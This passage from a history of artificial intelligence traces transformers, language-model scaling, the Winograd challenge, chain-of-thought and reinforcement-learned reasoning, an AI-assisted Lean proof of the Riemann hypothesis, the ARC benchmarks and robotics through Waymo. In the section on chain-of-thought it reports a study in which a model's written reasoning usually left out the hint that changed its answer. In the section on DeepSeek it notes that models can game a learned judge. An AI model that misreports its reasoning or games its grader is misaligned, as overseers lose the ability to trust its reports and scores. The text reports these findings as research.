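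Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed the bottleneck later that year with *attention*. Their network kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it calculated how relevant each source word was and averaged their lists, giving more weight to the more relevant words. On a standard English-to-French test, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A good statistical system still scored 33.3 on the same sentences, partly because the networks had a limited vocabulary. But neural translation improved quickly, and Google began switching its public translation service to it in 2016.

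In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the *transformer*, which dropped the recurrent networks and used attention to relate the words of a sentence to each other. Each word gets three lists of numbers, which the network calculates with learned weights. The *query* represents what the word is looking for, the *key* represents what it offers to others, and the *value* is the information it passes on. For a query q and a key k, each with d numbers, the score is:

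score = (q · k) / √d

Here q · k means multiplying the matching numbers in q and k and adding the results. The network raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the network is processing "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence. This example uses invented numbers and includes only three of the other words. The query for "pen" is (1, 2, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

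| Word | Key | q · k | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| was | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| in | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 2) |

The weighted average of the values is about (2.9, 0.6). The network adds this to its numbers for "pen" through a residual connection. If the sentence had been about ink, and "ink" had the same key but the value (−3, 1), the average would have been about (−1.8, 1.2). The numbers for "pen" now depend on what is in the pen, and later layers can use the difference to choose a translation. It makes no difference whether "box" is four words away or four hundred, as long as both words are in the text the network is reading.

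A transformer repeats this step in many layers, with several sets of queries, keys and values in each. It also needs a signal for each word's position, because the weighted average would otherwise be the same in any word order. The main drawback is that the network compares every word with every other, so 1,000 words require a million comparisons. But unlike the steps of a recurrent network, the comparisons do not depend on each other, so graphics processors can do them all at once. After three and a half days of training on eight processors, the 2017 network beat the best earlier results for English-to-German translation by more than 2 BLEU points.

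Attention lets the word "box" affect how a model interprets the word "pen", but the fact that boxes are bigger than writing pens must already be in the model's weights.

### Predicting the next word

That knowledge came from a simple task, predicting the next piece of a text from everything before it. A modern *language model* is a network trained to do this. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "The box would not go into his pen because the pen was too", and the next word is "small". If the network gave "small" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and raising the probability to 0.5 cuts it to 0.69. Grammar narrows the choice to adjectives, but preferring "small" to "large" requires something like knowledge of what fits into what. Training on text therefore rewards such knowledge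 without anyone labelling it or writing it down for the purpose, as the staff of Cyc had tried to do.

OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, pursued this idea with a series of transformers. In early 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there found that the average penalty fell smoothly and predictably as networks, datasets and computing power grew. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights reduced the penalty by about 16 per cent, as long as there was enough data and computing power. GPT-3, which followed in May, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, most of it from the web.

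GPT-3's most surprising ability was *few-shot learning*. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add a new English sentence, and have the model continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Given a few sample questions and answers, it answered 71 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA without looking anything up. It scored 39 BLEU points translating French into English, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate and only about 7 per cent of the words in its training text were in languages other than English.

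GPT-3's performance was also uneven. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two different sentences, which is very close to Bar-Hillel's problem. GPT-3 got 49 per cent right, while guessing would get 50. A model can evidently use a distinction when it continues a text and still fail a direct question about it, so a single test of this kind is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

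In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion words and parts of words. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. By then a model's training text was more than anyone could read in a lifetime. It in effect served as Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, though it was badly organised and contained many false statements.

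### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test for the kind of knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought machines would lack. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose work on language suggested the format. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what "it" refers to. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

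Every *Winograd schema* is a pair like this, in which changing a word or short phrase reverses the answer. Both versions have the same grammar, so grammar alone can't settle the answer. Levesque also wanted the problems to be impossible to solve by counting which words appear together. People find them easy, and translators solve them all the time. A French translator, for example, has to write "il" if "it" refers to the trophy and "elle" if it refers to the suitcase.

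The first contest took place in New York in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for a program that did as well as people. The opening round had 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from children's books and other published texts. The best program got 58 per cent right. Guessing would have given about 45 per cent, because some questions had more than two possible answers. Nobody qualified for the round with real schemas, so the organisers did not hold it.

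Language models changed this within three years. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced "it" with each candidate in turn and let their models calculate which sentence was more probable. Scores on the standard set of 273 problems, where guessing gives 50 per cent and people get about 92, rose quickly:

| System | Year | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
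| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with extra training on similar problems | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training on about 40,000 similar problems | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, with no examples | 2020 | 88.3% |

In 2022 Vid Kocijan and four colleagues, including two of the contest's organisers, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that programs had beaten the test but doubted that the programs had common sense.

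Good evidence supported their doubt. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 problems contained a giveaway. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and somebody has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees, so the word "repaired" is enough to identify the answer. Trinh and Le's models got 84 per cent of these 37 problems right, but only 61 per cent of the others. When Trichelair's team swapped the two candidates in sentences where this should have reversed the answer, the models often gave the same answer as before. Some problems had also appeared in training data. OpenAI reported that 45 per cent of the Winograd problems overlapped with GPT-3's training text, although GPT-3 scored less than 3 points lower on the rest.

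The 40,000 problems used to train RoBERTa came from WinoGrande, a collection that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had built to remove such shortcuts. They used a program to filter out problems that could be solved by simple word associations. RoBERTa scored only 79 per cent on the remaining problems, compared with 94 per cent for people, so shortcuts had probably inflated its score on the original set. A larger Google model reached 96 per cent on WinoGrande in 2022, but critics could still object that it had trained on tens of thousands of similar problems and picked up subtler patterns. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 87.5 per cent after seeing only five examples.

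Shortcuts explain much of the early progress but a declining share of later progress. It is hard to see how word association alone could produce a score of 87.5 per cent on problems chosen to defeat it. Some of the models' success must come from information about how things in the world usually behave, however they store it.

### Which premise failed

In mid-2024, Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, asked three systems to translate the pen sentence into Italian. GPT-4 chose "penna", the writing instrument. Google Translate and DeepL chose "recinto", an enclosure for animals such as sheep. Farrell, a professional translator, points out that an enclosure is a reasonable answer, since John might live on a farm and playpens are less common than they were. But he concludes that Bar-Hillel is still right, because machines have only the surrounding words, while people know the situation.

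His best example is a film title. Italian distributors released *Monty Python's Life of Brian* as *Brian di Nazareth*, and none of the three systems restored the English title when translating a sentence about the film. This is the kind of smooth, undetectable mistake that Bar-Hillel feared. But many texts mention the English title, so the mistake is weak evidence that machines can't have such knowledge. GPT-4's choice of "penna" is stranger, because its training text almost certainly included discussions of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and the sentence is now too famous to be much of a test for them.

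Mistakes on ordinary sentences lasted longer than the Winograd scores suggest. Davis (2016) kept a list of them in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, and was still adding mistakes by OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. Davis, who also co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, warns that the list is not a benchmark because he went looking for failures.

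Bar-Hillel's premise about sizes still holds. A system that ignores what is in the pen must interpret "pen" the same way whether it contains a box or ink, as IBM's method did. But he was wrong that no machine could have this knowledge. He assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia and devise a scheme for drawing inferences from it, and Cyc's history suggests that he judged this approach correctly. He also considered learning and dismissed it, which was reasonable for the learning machines of 1962 but not for every imaginable program. The solution combined Weaver's proposal to look at more of the surrounding words with training the machine beforehand on an enormous number of other texts.

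His point about the eight chairs remained valid for longer. People can derive endless facts from the ones they know, and GPT-3 was much better at recalling facts than at deriving them. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but it got 80 per cent of three-digit sums right, 26 per cent of four-digit sums and 9 per cent of five-digit sums. The method for adding is the same at every length, but each extra digit adds a step, and GPT-3 produced its answers without writing down the steps.

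## Reasoning in steps and solving unfamiliar problems, 1988 to 2026

GPT-3's trouble with longer sums fits an old objection to neural networks. In 1988 Fodor, the philosopher from the frame-problem dispute, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks lack a property basic to thought, which they called *systematicity*. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". People don't learn the two sentences separately, as a tourist learns lines from a phrasebook.

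Symbolic programs can be systematic because they build sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from the same three symbols, and either name can fill either place. A network, however, could learn to respond correctly to one sentence and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that if a network builds its representations from reusable parts, it is only a new way of running a symbolic program, and if it doesn't, it cannot explain why human thought is systematic.

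Critics replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can easily write rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. It remained unclear what networks learn from examples, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the following decades as inconclusive.

### Jumping twice

*Generalization without systematicity* (2017), by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, introduced a cleaner test called SCAN. A network reads a command in a tiny fragment of English and writes out the actions. The right output is JUMP JUMP for "jump twice" and LTURN WALK for "walk left". When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on a random selection of the 20,910 commands, the networks got 99.8 per cent of the others right.

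Lake and Baroni then removed every command containing "jump" from the training set, except "jump" by itself. The set still included "walk twice" and "run twice", but the best network got only about 1 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. A person who learns an invented verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". The best score was about 21 per cent on commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training.

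When Lake and Baroni held back "turn left" instead of "jump", accuracy was 90 per cent. The action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to produce it in many positions. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) adds that the networks had memorised real patterns in their training data. No word followed "jump" in training, and nothing in the data indicated that this would change.

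*Jump to better conclusions* objected that a network can do well on SCAN without generalising strongly, and proposed reversing the task so that networks translate actions into commands. But *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) had already found that networks failed even on new combinations of familiar words. After learning "right" and "around left", they correctly translated under 3 per cent of commands containing "around right". Convolutional networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were not systematic, so they had probably not mastered any of the rules.

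In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a different result in *Nature*. They trained a small transformer on many miniature languages, each with new meanings for its words. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations without changing its weights. On a test of this kind, people gave the systematic answer about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82 per cent. A version trained for SCAN got fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong, but it still failed completely on longer sequences.

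Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that nothing in a network's design guarantees systematicity, but they hadn't proved that networks can't acquire it. Language models still had surprising gaps. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This was a failure of recall, since models could reverse such a fact when it was in the prompt.

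### Writing out the steps

A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces. If it must add two five-digit numbers immediately, it has to do all the carrying within that calculation. *Chain-of-thought prompting* gets the model to write down the intermediate steps first. To add 48,273 and 36,859, it can write that 3 + 9 is 12, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over, then that 7 + 5 + 1 is 13, and so on up to 85,132. Each step is as easy as the first, and the text holds the results needed for the next one.

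In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which they put eight worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. On a set of primary-school word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's largest model, PaLM, from 18 to 57 per cent with no further training. Models with fewer than about 10 billion weights did not benefit, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" could improve accuracy without any examples. On one arithmetic test, accuracy rose from 18 to 79 per cent.

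Denny Zhou and colleagues, also at Google, used written steps on SCAN the same year. Their prompt had a model break a long command into short ones, translate the shortest first and use each answer to translate the next. With 14 examples, the model got 99.7 per cent of the longer sequences right, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting got 16 per cent. However, the model was following a method for breaking up commands that people had supplied.

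The steps a model writes are not always the real reason for its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint had changed the answer. The company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases.

### Learning from answers that can be checked

Examples of good reasoning are expensive to write, and people may not know the best way for a model to reason. But a program can easily check whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before answering. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 averaged 74 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published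 the method behind its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with each other. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost if a pack of three costs £2. A group of four attempts might look like this:

| Attempt | Approach | Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work out the number of packs | £8 | 1 | +1.73 |
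| 2 | Multiply 12 by £2 | £24 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Multiply 12 by £2 | £24 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Multiply 12 by £2, with a slip | £26 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column comes from:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct attempt more likely and every word of the others less likely. Limits on the size of the update stop one batch from changing the model too much.

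In a simplified case, a single weight w controls the choice of approach, and the probability p of choosing packs is the sigmoid s(w). At the start w is −1.10, so p is 25 per cent. By calculus, the first attempt pushes w up by its advantage × (1 − p), or 1.73 × 0.75 = 1.30. Each of the three wrong attempts also pushes w up, by 0.58 × p = 0.14, because making the wrong approach less likely makes the right one more likely. The four pushes average 0.43, so with a step size of 1, w rises to −0.67 and p rises to 34 per cent.

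DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the same olympiad exam rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. During training, it began to reason at greater length and to go back and correct mistakes, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for either. It also mixed English and Chinese in ways that were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 on some readable examples before the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek avoided using another network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without getting better at the task.

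The method has the same problem that game-playing programs had with Montezuma's Revenge. If every attempt at a problem fails, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. The training problems therefore have to be hard for the model, but not so hard that it almost never solves them.

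Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that such training mostly makes a model better at choosing solutions it could already find. Given hundreds of attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. This was good evidence about the models they tested, but given the mathematical results of 2026, the claim probably doesn't hold for longer training.

### The Illusion of Thinking

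In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves to solve with n discs. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero on hard ones. Near the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models also started to write less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method made little difference.

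In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also blamed the limit on output, because a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves. When asked instead for a short program to print the moves, models wrote a correct one. His objection about the river puzzles is decisive, but the output limit doesn't explain why accuracy had already collapsed by about 10 discs, which need 1,023 moves. At ten tokens per move, that solution takes about 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000.

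Small errors that add up explain much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of making 1,023 moves without a mistake, and almost no chance of making 32,767. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan for long, simple calculations, and OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps correctly. Two months later Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They also supplied the strategy, then asked a small language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer had come up clearly more often than any other. Apple's experiment had found a weakness in the models of early 2025, but it had not found a fixed limit on what language models can do.

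### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof instead of taking a vote. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It was written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

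In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but the attempt produced a related result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Alpöge's account, dates the successful work from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to its completion on 16 November. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that worked together in a much simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me".

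The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, and a zero of *multiplicity* 10 counts as ten of them. If such a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point of interest, there can be at most 100 such points. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude proposed imitating differentiation with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. He also admitted that he had little mastery of the specialised theory Claude used to carry it out.

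The original proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

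Nobody yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge has not published a readable account, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written-out version runs to about 60,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. The proof settles whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians had also hoped to learn something from it, and that will take longer. Claude could tell which steps would help, at least when a mathematician set the direction, which the provers of the 1960s had no way of doing.

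### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Models can learn mathematics from an enormous literature, but in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) wanted a test on which earlier study would help as little as possible. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at any one task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new.

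Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a memorised answer is useless, and there are too few examples for a network to learn the rule in the usual way. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

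Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) review the early results in *ARC-AGI-2*. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20 per cent with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Between then and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score reached only about 34 per cent. It rose to 55.5 per cent later in 2024, when contestants let their models adapt to each puzzle, for example by training them briefly on that puzzle's examples. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent at about $200 per puzzle and 88 per cent at about $20,000. The version OpenAI released to the public scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

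The test had a flaw in that brute-force search could solve many of its puzzles. The entries of 2020 had together solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles, mostly in this way. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was meant to resist brute-force search. Its puzzles combine several rules, or require a series of steps that each depend on the one before. At least two people solved each puzzle, although only about two-thirds of all human attempts at the test grids succeeded. In May 2025 no AI system scored above 3 per cent. By November Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 45 per cent.

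Some of this progress probably came from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours correctly even though it had received only numbers. It must have learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data. Developers can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. Such training makes the private puzzles familiar to a model even though it has never seen them.

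The third version, ARC-AGI-3, therefore uses private games that differ from the public ones. It is also interactive. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. To penalise blind trial and error, the score for each level is the square of:

number of actions a capable person needed / number of actions the AI needed

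An AI that takes 30 actions where the person took 10 gets 11 per cent. A run stops at about five times the human number of actions, so even the slowest successful run earns about 4 per cent for a level. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent, which means that models were finishing very few levels.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Later in 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

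| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The set-up discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also cut off the oldest moves once the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting off its oldest moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

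This may also explain the strange dip in the standard column. Astra has to think in the visible reply when it has no private reasoning, and the set-up preserves that reply. Allowing a little private reasoning probably moves some of the thinking out of the reply and into the private reasoning, which is lost.

The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because people remember their recent thoughts. The settings can't account for the whole score, because Sol had the same settings and scored only 38.3 per cent on easier games. Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. It described the games in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. Practice on similar games may have helped, but the private games were designed to make such practice less useful.

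Astra has met Chollet's standard of learning efficiently from experience, at least in games like these, but it still costs far more than people do. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Failures that remain

The 62.7 per cent result is still a measured failure of reasoning. The standard set-up gives Astra all the information it needs, and a model that always recorded the right information would lose little by forgetting the rest. ARC Prize therefore still reports both scores.

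It is also unclear whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned its rule well enough to use it elsewhere. Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but *PotARCin* (2026) argues that producing the correct grid is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule this well. The paper tests whether models can apply the same rule in several closely related tasks.

Failures are hardest to measure on problems without a clear right answer. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in March 2026 that models reason well only where they already have the relevant knowledge and can get exact feedback. Astra's success in unfamiliar games weakens the claim about knowledge. But the games still have fixed rules and show when a level is complete, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that models might solve the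 hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Wedding plans have no equivalent of a proof checker, so developers can't train or test a model on them in the same way.

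## Robots in the physical world, 1966 to 2026

AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at a medal-winning level before robots could reliably fold towels in an unfamiliar house. This pattern is known as *Moravec's paradox*, after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

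Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has improved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move too well to notice how hard it is. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, so a machine can match them more easily.

### Shakey

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at SRI built and tested Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera, a range finder and bump sensors. A computer in another room controlled it by radio. The computer looked for edges in the camera's picture and updated a list of facts, such as which room each box was in. A planner called STRIPS then searched for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and Shakey carried them out.

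STRIPS described each action by what had to be true beforehand and what it changed. To go from room A to room B, Shakey had to be in A, and the door had to be open. Afterwards, the planner deleted "Shakey is in A" from its list of facts and added "Shakey is in B". It assumed every other fact stayed the same, which was a practical way around the frame problem.

Shakey stood still while the computer worked, so its plans were reliable only if nothing else moved. Its wheels slipped, so it had to keep taking pictures to correct its estimate of its position. The researchers kept the rooms almost bare, with large, plain blocks, to make edges easy to find.

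Moravec had similar trouble with a robot, the Stanford Cart. It moved about a metre at a time, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes after each move to analyse new pictures. In 1979 it took about five hours to cross a 20-metre room full of chairs. Outdoors, the shadows moved so far during a run that they confused the program.

### Brooks's layers

In 1986 Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed doing without the central list of facts and the planner. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors directly to motors. In the first robot, Allen, the bottom layer steered away from anything the sonar detected. The second chose a new random direction about every ten seconds, and the third headed for distant open spaces. A higher layer could override a lower one's signals, but the lower layers kept running, so Allen still swerved if someone stepped in front of it while it was crossing the room.

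A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks. Its arm moved until the fingers were on either side of a can, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between them. Brooks also co-founded iRobot, which in 2002 began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that could cover a floor without a map. The company has sold tens of millions of Roombas.

Brooks had bypassed slow planning, but only for tasks that need little memory. A robot that keeps no record of where things are can't go back to the kitchen for a cup it saw an hour ago. Someone also had to design each behaviour by hand, and a new layer could interfere with the others. In 1993 Brooks's group began building Cog, a humanoid meant to develop some of a child's abilities, but abandoned it about ten years later, far short of that goal. iRobot added maps to its more expensive Roombas in 2015.

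### From the desert to robotaxis

DARPA offered a prize of $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. In March 2004, the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile course before getting stuck. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, took just under seven hours.

The teams had much the same sensors available for both races, and mostly improved their software and did more testing. Stanley measured the ground ahead with lasers on its roof. An error of half a degree in its estimated tilt would make ground 20 metres away seem about 17 centimetres too high or too low, enough to look like an obstacle. The Stanford team therefore programmed it to calculate how likely each apparent obstacle was to be a measurement error. To tune this calculation, they had a person drive Stanley through the desert, and the program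 treated all the ground the car had driven over as safe. The share of safe ground wrongly classified as an obstacle fell from about 12.6 per cent to well under 0.1 per cent.

The lasers were reliable only up to about 22 metres, which was too short a range for driving at high speed. Stanley therefore learned the colour of the ground classified as safe from the laser data, and used its camera to find similar ground further ahead.

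The desert course had no ordinary traffic, and DARPA supplied the route. City driving took much longer. Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009, and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026, Waymo served 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). That month it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's remote staff still help the cars, and did so about four times for every 100 rides between July and September.

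The best independent safety figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, that was 68 per cent fewer than human drivers had in the same cities. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

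Waymo publishes more recent figures, based on crash reports that operators must file with the federal government. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 such crashes instead of 58. The human figures exclude freeways. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, which covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

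Differences this large are hard to explain away, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. Deaths are so rare, at about one per 80 million miles for American drivers, that measuring their rate precisely will take far more driving. As IIHS notes, no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, so the obstacle remains, though it is much smaller than it was.

### Learning to handle things

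A self-driving car has to avoid touching things, but a robot has to touch a towel to fold it. Practice is also slow. At ten seconds per attempt, a single robot needs almost four months of non-stop work to make a million attempts.

Researchers can train robots in a simulation, where thousands of copies can practise at once through reinforcement learning without breaking anything. But a simulation never matches reality exactly, and a network can come to depend on the simulation's errors. Researchers therefore vary the simulated friction, weights and delays at random, so that the network has to cope with many slightly different worlds and may then cope with the real one too.

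In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. An ordinary algorithm worked out which turns to make, so the network only had to move the fingers. The hand succeeded in just 20 per cent of attempts on the hardest scrambles. Simulation worked better for walking, because feet on hard ground are easier to simulate than fingers on cloth. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich reported that their four-legged robot had completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people.

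The other main approach is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a language model that can also process images, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes π0.7, a 2026 model that combines a language model of four billion weights with a network of 860 million weights that generates the motions.

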